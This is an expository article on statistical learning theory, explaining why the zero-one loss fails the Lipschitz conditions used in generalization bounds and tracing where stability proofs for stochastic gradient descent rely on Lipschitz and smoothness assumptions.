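# Lipschitz assumptions on the loss in generalization theory, and why the zero-one loss violates them

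## The generalization gap and what Lipschitz and smooth mean

In machine learning, generalization theory deals with how well a model will do on new data, given how well it does on its training data. Its main results are inequalities, called bounds. Many of the conditions they require concern the loss, the function that turns a model's output and the right answer into a penalty. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), existing bounds commonly assume either that the loss never exceeds a known constant or that it is Lipschitz with a known constant. Lipschitz means, roughly, that a small change in the model can change the loss only a little.

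People usually want to know a classifier's error rate, which is the average of its zero-one loss. This loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so it is bounded by 1, but it is not Lipschitz because it jumps where the predicted label changes.

### Scores, margins and risks

Take a spam filter, with the label y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for everything else. Most classifiers, neural networks included, do not produce a label directly. They compute a real number, the score f(x; w), from the input x and the parameters w, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Then they threshold the score at zero: a positive score gives the label +1, any other score gives −1. The margin is the score with its sign arranged so that a positive value means a right label:

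m = y · f(x; w)

A message with score 2.3 has margin 2.3 if it is spam and −2.3 if it is not. A score of exactly zero counts as an error under a common convention. With more than two labels, the model computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. The margin is then the correct label's score minus the highest of the other scores.

The zero-one loss is 1 when m ≤ 0 and 0 when m > 0. Write z for an example, that is, the pair (x, y), and ℓ(w; z) for the loss on z of the model with parameters w, whichever loss that happens to be. The population risk R(w) is the average loss over the distribution from which the examples come. The empirical risk Rₛ(w) is the average over the n training examples:

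R(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)]

Rₛ(w) = (1/n) · (ℓ(w; z₁) + … + ℓ(w; zₙ))

The generalization gap is the difference R(w) − Rₛ(w). Theorists try to bound it because computing it exactly would require knowing the distribution. If a filter mislabels 2% of its training messages and 5% of new ones, its gap in the zero-one loss, called the accuracy gap, is 3 percentage points. The filter also has a loss gap, which is the same difference computed with the loss that training minimises.

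The sign of the generalization gap varies between papers. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, subtract in the other order, so their "generalization error" is negative when a model does worse on new data. They bound its absolute value, so the sign doesn't affect the bound.

The generalization gap needs a theory because training chooses w by looking at the examples. If w were fixed before the examples were drawn, the empirical risk would be an average of n independent draws, and for large n it would be close to the population risk. But training can choose a w that suits those examples and no others. Sutherland (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, illustrates this with a regression problem, where the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error. The data scatter around a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 has an average squared error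 of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on the test points. A polynomial of degree 14 has a training error of 0.00 and a test error of 778,473.

### Why training does not use the zero-one loss

The standard way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step t it picks one training example (or a small batch), computes the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

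wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ; z)

Here αₜ is the step size and z is the example picked at step t. Some implementations pick an example at random at each step, while others shuffle the training set and go through it repeatedly. Hardt and colleagues analyze both.

Gradient-based methods cannot minimise the zero-one loss. As a function of the margin, the loss is 1 to the left of zero and 0 to the right, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. The update becomes wₜ₊₁ = wₜ, whether the model got the example right or badly wrong. Minimising the number of errors directly is possible in principle, but it requires a combinatorial search over which examples to get right, which is hard in the worst case even for linear classifiers.

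So people train on a different loss, one that falls gradually as the margin grows. The usual names for it are training loss and surrogate loss. (Some textbooks use "training loss" for the empirical risk instead.) Two common choices for a pair of labels are

logistic loss: ln(1 + exp(−m))

hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)

Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, use the hinge loss. The logistic loss is the two-label case of cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural network classifiers. With k labels and scores s₁, …, sₖ, cross-entropy is −s_right + ln(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)), where s_right is the score of the right label. For k = 2 this reduces to ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the right label's score minus the other label's score.

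| Margin m | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Slope of the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.74 | −0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The last column determines how far each example moves the parameters. For a linear classifier, whose score is the dot product w · x, one SGD step on the logistic loss adds αₜ · y · x / (1 + exp(m)) to w. An example with margin −2 therefore moves the parameters about seven times as far as an example of the same length with margin 2. Between the two middle rows, which are on opposite sides of the threshold, the margin changes by 0.2, the logistic loss by 0.1, the hinge loss by 0.2 and the zero-one loss by 1.

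### Lipschitz and smooth

A function g is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs u and v,

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

where ‖u − v‖ is the ordinary distance between them. If g has a gradient everywhere, this is the same as requiring that the gradient never be longer than L. Hardt and colleagues state the condition in that form. The absolute value |u| is 1-Lipschitz in spite of its corner at zero. The square u² is not Lipschitz on the whole line, since its slope 2u grows without limit, but on the interval from −B to B it is 2B-Lipschitz. The domain is thus part of the condition.

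A function g is β-smooth if it has a gradient and the gradient is itself β-Lipschitz:

‖∇g(u) − ∇g(v)‖ ≤ β · ‖u − v‖

For a twice-differentiable function of one variable, β-smoothness means that the second derivative never exceeds β in absolute value. (Elsewhere in mathematics, "smooth" often means having derivatives of every order.) Being Lipschitz and being smooth are independent properties, and neither implies the other. The function u² is 2-smooth but not Lipschitz on the real line. The hinge loss is 1-Lipschitz in the margin m, but its slope jumps from −1 to 0 at m = 1, so it is not β-smooth for any β.

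The logistic loss satisfies both conditions, and the calculation is short. Let g(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)). By the chain rule,

g′(m) = −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = −1 / (1 + exp(m))

The denominator is always larger than 1, so the slope lies strictly between −1 and 0, and g is 1-Lipschitz. Now write p = 1 / (1 + exp(m)), a number between 0 and 1, so that g′(m) = −p. Differentiating once more gives

g″(m) = p(1 − p)

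The product p(1 − p) is largest at the threshold m = 0, where p = 1/2 and the product equals 1/4. The logistic loss is therefore 1/4-smooth. Both constants are the same if we use the score instead of the margin, because the two differ at most in sign. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, gives the hinge and logistic losses as the standard examples of convex, 1-Lipschitz surrogates.

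The constants just found describe how the loss responds to the score. Many theorems instead require constants for how the loss responds to the parameters, which also depend on how the model maps parameters to scores. For a linear classifier, these are easy to compute. Moving w by some distance moves the score w · x by at most that distance times ‖x‖, so the logistic loss is ‖x‖-Lipschitz in the parameters and, by a similar argument, ‖x‖²/4-smooth. If every input has norm at most 10, the constants are 10 and 25.

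A neural network's loss can be Lipschitz in the score without being Lipschitz in the parameters. For example, suppose a network has two scalar weights a and b and the score a · b · x. The derivative of the score with respect to a is b · x, which grows without limit as b grows. The logistic loss is still 1-Lipschitz in the score, but no single constant works for the parameters over the whole plane. Theorists commonly either confine the parameters to a bounded region or require the Lipschitz inequality only on the parameters that training visits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) takes the second approach in one of its seven standing assumptions, which requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the parameters on the set that the optimizer visits, with a constant that may depend on the data and on the randomness of the run. The Lipschitz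 condition can also apply to a third input, the data point x, which matters for questions such as robustness to small changes in an image. A loss can be Lipschitz in any one of these inputs and not in another.

If a loss is Lipschitz, a proof can use the fact that two models are close to show that their losses are close on every example. Proofs about generalization often compare the trained model with another model, such as the one that training would have produced had one example been different, or the nearest member of a finite list of representative models. Sutherland (2024), in *PAC Learning; Infinite H*, makes the comparison in two steps, showing that similar parameters give similar predictions and that similar predictions give similar losses. Suppose two linear filters have parameters 0.001 apart and no message's feature vector is longer than 10. Their scores then differ by at most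 0.01 on any message, and so do their logistic losses. This holds for future messages as well as those in the training set, so the two population risks are also within 0.01 of each other, even though we can't compute either one. In the analysis of SGD by Hardt and colleagues, the same inequality reduces a question about losses to the question of how far apart two training runs drift if their data differ in one example. With the zero-one loss, the step from predictions to losses fails because a shift of 0.01 in the score can flip the predicted label and change the loss by 1.

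### Which loss is meant

A paper on generalization can involve up to three losses, often all written ℓ: the loss that SGD minimises, the loss whose gap the theorem bounds, and the loss whose gap the experiment reports. The first needs informative gradients. The second must satisfy whatever the proof assumes, which may be that the loss is Lipschitz or only that it is bounded. The third only has to be computable on a test set, as the zero-one loss is.

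Confusing the loss gap with the accuracy gap leads to wrong conclusions, because one can change while the other stays the same. Multiplying all the parameters of a linear classifier by ten preserves the sign of every score, so no predicted label changes and the accuracy gap stays the same. However, the logistic loss on a message with margin −2 rises from 2.13 to 20. If such errors are more common among new messages than in the training set, the loss gap can grow several times over.

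Hardt and colleagues use the same loss function in the SGD update and in the risks. For a model trained with the logistic loss, their theorem for SGD on convex losses is therefore about the loss gap, and reaching the error rate takes a further argument. *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry* (2025) gives an argument of this kind. It analyses the generalization error for the hinge loss, then uses known results about surrogate losses to reach the zero-one loss. The resulting bound is on the excess risk, which is how far the error rate lies above the best achievable one, and not on the accuracy gap. The main bound in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) requires a Lipschitz loss, and an appendix states that it does not apply to the top-1 accuracy loss, which is the zero-one loss for many labels.

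Theory and experiment can also use different losses within one paper. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, prove theorems about the set of parameters that an optimizer visits. The theorems that use the geometry of this set assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters. Their table of measured gaps, for an image classifier and a graph classifier, uses the zero-one loss. The largest gaps along the optimizer's path average between 4.6 and 12.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the training settings. The table also gives theoretical bounds of about 48 to 105 points, but these come from a simpler inequality for finite sets of models, which requires no Lipschitz constant. The table therefore does not test the Lipschitz-based theorems on the zero-one loss, although the paper writes ℓ for both losses.

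## How the zero-one loss fails the condition

A classifier with a single parameter is enough to show the failure. Let its score be w · x, and let the only example be x = 1 with label y = +1, so that the score equals w. Now compare w = ε/2 with w = −ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. At ε/2 the classifier predicts +1 and the zero-one loss is 0. At −ε/2 it predicts −1 and the loss is 1. A Lipschitz constant L would have to satisfy

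1 = |ℓ(ε/2) − ℓ(−ε/2)| ≤ L · ε

so L would have to be at least 1/ε. That is 10 for ε = 0.1 and 1,000 for ε = 0.001, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, no finite L works. The logistic losses at the same two points differ by exactly ε/2, whatever ε is.

Here the score and the parameter are the same number, so the zero-one loss is not Lipschitz in either. In larger models they differ, and proofs use the Lipschitz condition in the score at one step and in the parameters at another.

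### In the score

Bounds for whole classes of functions start with the Rademacher complexity of the scores, which measures how well the possible score functions can match random signs on a sample. The proof then passes from scores to losses. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the score, this step, known as contraction, multiplies the complexity by at most L. The main proof in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* uses the assumption on the loss at the contraction step, and L remains as a factor in the final bound, so L must be finite for the bound to hold.

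Restricting the scores to a bounded interval makes the squared loss Lipschitz, but not the zero-one loss, because every interval around the threshold contains pairs like ε/2 and −ε/2, whose losses differ by 1 however small ε is. If every score were at least γ > 0 in absolute value, two scores with different losses would be at least 2γ apart, and the zero-one loss would be 1/(2γ)-Lipschitz on the scores that occur. But this bound would have to hold for new examples too, and meeting it on the training set doesn't guarantee that.

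With more than two labels, the jump occurs wherever the two highest scores tie and one of them belongs to the right label. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores (2.001, 2.000, −1) and the first label is right. Swapping the first two scores moves the output vector by about 0.0014 and changes the top-1 loss from 0 to 1, a ratio of about 700. An appendix of *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* makes the same argument in general. A correctly classified input on the decision boundary and a misclassified one just across it can have arbitrarily close outputs, while their losses differ by 1. The paper also proves that cross-entropy is √2-Lipschitz in the vector of scores, for any number of labels. In the three-label example, the cross-entropy changes by only 0.001.

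### Corners and jumps

The zero-one loss is not Lipschitz. Calling it "non-smooth", as is common, understates the problem, because the hinge loss is also non-smooth but is still Lipschitz. The table compares six losses as functions of the score s on the whole real line. The squared and absolute losses come from regression, where y is a number. For the other four, y is +1 or −1 and m = y · s is the margin.

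| Loss | Formula | Continuous? | Lipschitz in the score? | Smooth in the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (s − y)² | yes | no, the slope grows without limit | yes, β = 2 |
| Absolute | \|s − y\| | yes | yes, L = 1 | no, corner at s = y |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | yes | yes, L = 1 | no, corner at m = 1 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−m)) | yes | yes, L = 1 | yes, β = 1/4 |
| Ramp of width γ | 1 for m ≤ 0, 1 − m/γ in between, 0 for m ≥ γ | yes | yes, L = 1/γ | no, corners at 0 and γ |
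| Zero-one | 1 for m ≤ 0, 0 for m > 0 | no, jump at m = 0 | no | no |

Neither the squared loss nor the zero-one loss is Lipschitz, but for different reasons. The squared loss fails only far from the target, where its slope grows without limit, so bounding |s − y| makes it Lipschitz. The Huber loss also avoids the problem, because it is quadratic near the target and linear further out. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) attributes the Huber loss's advantage over the squared loss to its smaller Lipschitz constant. The zero-one loss fails at the decision threshold, where it jumps between 0 and 1. The ramp loss, which margin bounds rely on, replaces this jump with a slope of 1/γ.

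A corner in the loss can weaken a guarantee, but a jump is worse because it removes the inequality on which the proof depends. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) shows the effect of a corner using the absolute loss and a problem with 2n equally likely inputs. The target for each input is either 1/√n or −1/√n, decided by a coin flip. A linear predictor with zero loss exists, but n training examples reveal at most n of the 2n signs. On the remaining inputs, at least half of the total, any learner has an expected loss of at least 1/√n, so its risk is at least 1/(2√n). For smooth non-negative losses, the same paper proves rates of about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, when a perfect predictor exists. With 10,000 examples, the risk is at least 0.005 for the absolute loss in this problem, compared with something on the order of 0.0001 for a smooth loss.

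### In the parameters

Stability proofs compare two training runs, and covering proofs use a finite list of representative models. Both bound the difference between two losses by multiplying the distance between the parameter vectors by the Lipschitz constant L.

In the earlier example of linear filters with parameters 0.001 apart, the scores differed by at most 0.01. The zero-one loss can then change by 1 on every example whose score is within 0.01 of zero, and the proof doesn't limit how many such examples there are. A finer list, with a spacing of 0.000001, narrows this range to scores within 0.00001 of zero, but a classifier could still have many examples there. Bounding their number requires an assumption about the distribution of the scores. The logistic loss doesn't need this assumption because it satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

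### In the data point

The third way to use the condition is to hold the model fixed and move the data. The relevant distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁ between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a heap of earth of total weight 1, W₁ is the smallest average distance over which one must carry the earth to turn one heap into the other. Let P be the data distribution, and let Pₛ be the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each training example. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the example z, then

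R(w) − Rₛ(w) ≤ L · W₁(P, Pₛ)

The inequality follows from the plan that carries P onto Pₛ while moving probability the least average distance. Each bit of probability moves from a point z to a training example z′, and the loss changes by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over the plan gives the inequality. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, W₁ is exactly the largest difference in averages that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between the two distributions. *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues, 2021) uses this duality as its main tool.

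The constant L covers both the loss and the model. *Generalization within in silico screening* (2023) proves a version for all predictors that are μ-Lipschitz in the input, with a λ-Lipschitz loss. In that version, L is the product λμ, the average of W₁ over random training sets replaces W₁, and an extra term accounts for sampling fluctuations. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) applies the same idea to the absolute and squared losses. It restricts labels and predictions to [−b, b], which makes the squared loss Lipschitz.

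Even for Lipschitz losses, the inequality is often weak, because a growing sample covers a high-dimensional space slowly. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* cites a rate of n^(−1/d) for general Lipschitz functions of d inputs. At that rate, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as much data when d = 10. The ImageNet images in the paper's experiments have d = 150,528.

No L makes the inequality hold in general for the zero-one loss. Suppose half of all inputs lie at x = ε/2 and half at x = −ε/2, all with the label +1, and the classifier predicts the sign of x. Its population error rate is 50%. If 40 of 100 training examples fall on the negative side, the empirical error rate is 40%, so the accuracy gap is 10 percentage points. Turning the population into the sample requires moving a tenth of the weight a distance ε, so W₁ = 0.1 · ε. With ε = 0.001, W₁ is 0.0001, and L would have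 to be at least 1,000. Moving the two points closer together makes W₁ smaller but leaves the gap at 10 points, so the required L grows without bound.

Another distance between distributions, total variation, does work for losses with jumps. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) study classifiers applied to a new data distribution after training. They show that a binary classifier's error rates on two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. The proof needs only a bounded loss. However, this bound is useless for the generalization gap when inputs are continuous. The event "x is one of the n training inputs" has probability 1 under Pₛ and 0 under P, so the distance is 1 and the inequality allows a gap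 of 100 percentage points.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues connect W₁ and the total variation distance through the discrete metric, under which any two different points are at distance 1. Every function with values between a and b is then (b − a)-Lipschitz, so the zero-one loss is 1-Lipschitz, and W₁ becomes the total variation distance. They apply this to distributions over parameters instead of data. Their bound on the expected gap compares the distribution of the trained parameters with their distribution conditional on a single training example. The comparison uses W₁ with the usual distance if the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, and total variation if the loss is only bounded.

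The drawback of the discrete metric is that a tiny change in the parameters counts as much as a large one. In one example, the algorithm estimates the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the loss is the distance from the estimate to the data point. The true gap shrinks like 1/n, but an earlier bound for the one-dimensional case, which uses information about individual examples and ignores distances between parameters, shrinks only like 1/√n. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) includes a theorem that requires the loss to be both bounded and Lipschitz in the parameters, and the zero-one loss is bounded but not Lipschitz.

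### What averaging restores

Averaging the zero-one loss over n training examples does not smooth out its jumps, although averaging can do so in other cases. Each example adds a jump of size 1/n at the parameters where its score crosses zero. With 1,000 examples, the empirical error rate must be a multiple of 0.1%, so any change in it is at least 0.1 percentage points, however small the move in w. The ratio from the opening example falls from 1/ε to 1/(nε), which is still unbounded.

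The population error rate can behave much better. Ghanbari, Li and Scheinberg (2019), in *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers*, point out that the error rate of a linear classifier is a smooth function of w, except at w = 0, if the scores have a smooth cumulative distribution function. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋, they obtain

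R(w) = P(y = +1) · (1 − Φ(μ₊/σ₊)) + P(y = −1) · Φ(μ₋/σ₋)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This formula has useful gradients. They estimate the means and covariances from the training data and minimise the resulting function directly, and report test accuracy similar to or better than that of standard methods.

The exception at w = 0 is unavoidable. Multiplying w by a positive number α changes no predicted label, so αw has the same error rate as w. If w has an error rate of 5%, then −w has an error rate of 95% (leaving aside scores of exactly zero). The error rates of αw and −αw therefore differ by 90 percentage points for every α, although the distance between the two vectors goes to zero as α does.

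Away from the origin there is a case simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the true label is the sign of w\* · x, for some weight vector w\*. Let θ be the angle between w and w\*. Both scores depend only on the part of x that lies in the plane of w and w\*, and every direction in that plane is equally likely. The classifier is wrong when this direction falls into one of two opposite wedges, each with an opening angle of θ. The full circle is 2π, so

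R(w) = 2θ / 2π = θ/π

An angle of 3.6 degrees gives an error rate of 2%. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that θ/π remains a lower bound on the disagreement if one of the two boundaries does not pass through the origin. If both rules add the same offset t to their scores, and the weight vectors have length 1, the disagreement is at most (θ/π) · exp(−t²/2), according to *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023). With t = 2 and an angle of 3.6 degrees, the rules disagree on at most 0.27% of inputs, because few inputs lie near the boundary. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) proves a bound of the same form, up to a constant, for small angles. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) goes beyond the Gaussian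 and bounds the disagreement above and below in terms of the angle for a wider family of distributions, with a small extra term in the upper bound.

If the weight vector moves from w to w′, the predicted label changes only for inputs in the wedges between the two decision boundaries, so the error rate changes by at most the angle between w and w′ divided by π, even if the labels are noisy. For vectors of length at least r, that angle is at most π · ‖w − w′‖ / (2r). The population error rate is thus 1/(2r)-Lipschitz in w outside a ball of radius r around the origin.

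### Why a Lipschitz population error rate is not enough

A Lipschitz population error rate R does not constrain the error rate on the training set. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian in at least n dimensions and the labels are fair coin flips. Every w then has a population error rate of 50%, so R is constant and therefore Lipschitz with L = 0. But the n training inputs are linearly independent with probability 1, so some w fits all n labels, and its accuracy gap is 50 percentage points.

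The proofs must control both the population risk R and the empirical risk Rₛ. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), one Wasserstein bound uses the fact that an L-Lipschitz loss makes the gap R(w) − Rₛ(w) a 2L-Lipschitz function of w, with each risk contributing one L. With the zero-one loss and Gaussian inputs, R is Lipschitz away from the origin, but Rₛ still jumps, so the gap does too. Stability proofs often compare two trained models on one fixed example, so there is no averaging over examples to smooth the jump.

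*A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) uses a Lipschitz population risk but relies on other tools to control the generalization gap. The paper studies SGD with added Gaussian noise and applies it to linear classifiers with the zero-one loss. It assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere and keeps ‖w‖ between 1/2 and 1. By the calculation above, the population error rate is then 1-Lipschitz. Since the empirical error rate has no useful gradient, the algorithm works on a version smoothed by random noise. Under a condition on the label noise, it finds a classifier close to the best one in polynomial time. But the general theorem behind this result separately assumes that the empirical and population risks are close for all permitted parameters. The paper cites the VC dimension (a measure of how many points a class can label in every possible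 way) and the Rademacher complexity as ways to get this bound on the generalization gap.

The smoothness of the population error rate comes from the distribution of the inputs, which is unknown in practice, and not from the loss. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, as images with 8-bit pixels do, the population error rate is also a step function, although its steps may be far too small to notice.

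### Cross-entropy in a deep network

Cross-entropy does not always satisfy the conditions of these theorems either. Many theorems need a Lipschitz constant with respect to the parameters, and the earlier network with two weights had none on the whole plane. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, call a uniform Lipschitz condition in the parameters too strict for deep learning models, and they consider it unattainable on an unbounded parameter space. For bounded parameters, they cite a 2020 result by Herrera and colleagues that the constants of fully connected networks are typically polynomial in the width and exponential in the depth.

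To illustrate the exponential growth, let the score be w₁ · w₂ · … · w₅₀ · x, with each of the 50 scalar weights between −2 and 2. At x = 1, when every weight is 2, the derivative of the score with respect to any one weight is 2⁴⁹. If the true label is −1, the slope of the logistic loss there is almost exactly 1 in absolute value, so the Lipschitz constant in the parameters is at least 5.6 × 10¹⁴. When every weight is 1/2, the same derivative is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The worst case over the whole region may therefore be unrepresentative of the parameters reached in training, which is a reason to require the condition only on those. For the zero-one loss, a smaller region helps only if no example's predicted label changes between any two nearby parameter vectors in it.

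Lipschitz constants with respect to the data point grow similarly. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) finds that, for networks with random weights, upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant in the input rise exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) reports that estimates for trained networks with 20 units per hidden layer also rise exponentially with depth.

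Cross-entropy loses its good Lipschitz constant in the output if the output is measured in probabilities instead of scores. The loss is then −ln p, where p is the probability of the right label, and its slope −1/p grows without bound in magnitude as p approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues obtain a Lipschitz constant of 1/(δ · ln 2), using logarithms to base 2, by assuming that every label has a probability of at least δ. With δ = 0.01, this constant is about 144. But δ can be tiny in practice. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* reports margins of up to about 30 on the ImageNet training set. At a margin of 30, every other label has a probability below 10⁻¹³, so the constant exceeds 10¹³.

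The zero-one loss never exceeds 1, so a single example can change the empirical error rate by at most 1/n, whatever the parameters are. With cross-entropy, one confident mistake can dominate the average. Dupuis and colleagues do without the Lipschitz condition, but their main assumption still requires the loss to be continuous and bounded. The zero-one loss fails this assumption because it is not continuous, and cross-entropy fails it because it is unbounded unless one restricts the scores or clips the loss.

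## Where proofs about stochastic gradient descent use the two conditions

If a model depends heavily on individual training examples, its loss on those examples is a poor guide to its loss on new ones. Stability theory measures this dependence by replacing one training example, training again and comparing the two results. Hardt and colleagues bounded the difference for SGD by following both training runs step by step. Their proof for convex losses uses smoothness once and the Lipschitz condition twice. Only the second use of the Lipschitz condition concerns the loss on which we evaluate the model.

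### Two kinds of stability

Let S and S′ be training sets of n examples that differ in a single example, and let A(S) be the parameters that training on S produces. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every example z,

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

The expectation is only over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order in which SGD draws the examples. The inequality must hold even for the worst-case data sets and z.

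Argument stability is about the parameters, which are the argument of the loss function. It requires, for every such pair,

E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ δ

If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, an algorithm with argument stability δ is Lδ-uniformly stable.

Uniform stability bounds the expected generalization gap, and the proof is a swap. Draw a training set S and n further examples z₁′, …, zₙ′ from the same distribution. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by zᵢ′. The example zᵢ plays the same role for A(S) as zᵢ′ does for A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), so the expected loss of A(S) on zᵢ equals the expected loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on zᵢ′. The expected population risk is the expected loss of A(S) on zᵢ′, which is not in S. Therefore

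E[R(A(S)) − Rₛ(A(S))] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S); zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ′)]

Each term on the right compares two models whose training sets differ in one example, so each is at most ε in absolute value, and so is the expected gap.

This argument doesn't require a Lipschitz loss, so it also holds for the zero-one loss. For example, if the inputs are continuous and the labels are fair coin flips, a classifier that memorises the label of every training input and predicts +1 for all other inputs has a training error of 0 and an error rate of 50% on new data. Putting the example (x, −1) into the training set changes the zero-one loss on that example from 1 to 0, so ε = 1 and the classifier is as unstable as possible.

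### The proof for convex losses

Suppose that the training loss on every example is convex, β-smooth and L-Lipschitz in the parameters. SGD runs for T steps with step sizes αₜ ≤ 2/β, once on S and once on S′. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same random sequence of example indices. Let dₜ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after t steps, so d₀ = 0.

At most steps, SGD picks an example that S and S′ share. Both runs then apply the same update, but from different points. Write u for the difference between the two parameter vectors and D for the difference between the two gradients. The squared distance after the step is

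‖u − αD‖² = ‖u‖² − 2α(u · D) + α²‖D‖²

Convex and β-smooth functions are co-coercive, meaning that u · D ≥ ‖D‖²/β. The right-hand side is therefore at most ‖u‖² − α(2/β − α)‖D‖². This is no larger than ‖u‖² when α ≤ 2/β, so the runs do not move apart. The one-dimensional loss βw²/2 shows why the step size is limited to 2/β. A gradient step multiplies w by 1 − αβ, which lies between −1 and 1 exactly when 0 ≤ α ≤ 2/β.

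With probability 1/n, SGD picks the example in which the two sets differ. The two gradients may then have nothing to do with each other, but neither is longer than L. Each run moves by at most αₜL, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜL. Putting the two cases together,

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ E[dₜ] + 2αₜL/n

and adding up the steps gives

E[d_T] ≤ (2L/n) · (α₁ + … + α_T)

This is a bound on argument stability. The last line of the proof turns it into a bound on the loss. For any example z, the Lipschitz condition gives |ℓ(w_T; z) − ℓ(w′_T; z)| ≤ L · d_T, so SGD is uniformly stable with

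ε = (2L²/n) · (α₁ + … + α_T)

For example, the logistic loss of a linear classifier has L = 1 and β = 1/4 when the inputs have norm at most 1. With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes add up to 100, so the expected loss gap is at most 2 · 100 / 50,000 = 0.004, however many parameters the classifier has. If the inputs have norm up to 10, L is 10 and the bound rises to 0.4. Hardt and colleagues also show that returning the average of the parameter vectors over the run, instead of the last one, halves the bound.

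| Step of the proof | Condition | Loss that must satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| SGD picks a shared example, and the runs do not move apart | convex, β-smooth, step size at most 2/β | training loss |
| SGD picks the differing example, and the distance grows by at most 2αₜL | L-Lipschitz in the parameters | training loss |
| At the end, distance between parameters becomes difference in loss | L-Lipschitz in the parameters | evaluated loss |

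The factor L² appears because the theorem uses the same loss for training and evaluation. If the training loss has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the evaluated loss has constant L₂, the same proof gives a bound of (2L₁L₂/n) times the sum of the step sizes. Some common training techniques reduce L₁ but not L₂. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a chosen length, which limits how far a single step can move the parameters. Dropout, which Hardt and colleagues model as setting a random part of the gradient to zero, also shortens the average step.

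### The zero-one loss in the last line

If we still train with the logistic loss but evaluate the classifier with the zero-one loss, the first two rows of the table still hold, and the expected distance between the two parameter vectors is still at most 0.004. Since the inputs have norm at most 1, the expected difference between the two scores of any message is also at most 0.004. Only the last line of the proof fails, because no finite L₂ exists.

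If we evaluate with a ramp loss, the bound grows as the ramp gets steeper. A ramp of width 0.1 has L₂ = 10, which gives a bound of 0.04. A ramp of width 0.001 has L₂ = 1000, which gives a bound of 4, and this is uninformative because the ramp loss never exceeds 1. Uniform stability also has to hold for the worst z, which here is a message whose scores in the two runs are on opposite sides of zero, so its zero-one loss differs by 1.

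A much weaker bound needs no Lipschitz condition. Until SGD picks the differing example, the two runs are identical, and so are their predictions. If SGD picks examples at random, the chance that it never picks this one in 10,000 steps is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. The zero-one loss is therefore uniformly stable with ε = 0.18, about 45 times the bound for the logistic loss. This argument is of little use for longer runs, because the chance of having picked the example reaches 95% after three passes' worth of steps. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, point out that bounds of this type, of order T/n, are informative only if T is small compared with n, so that part of the training set goes unused.

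### Longer runs

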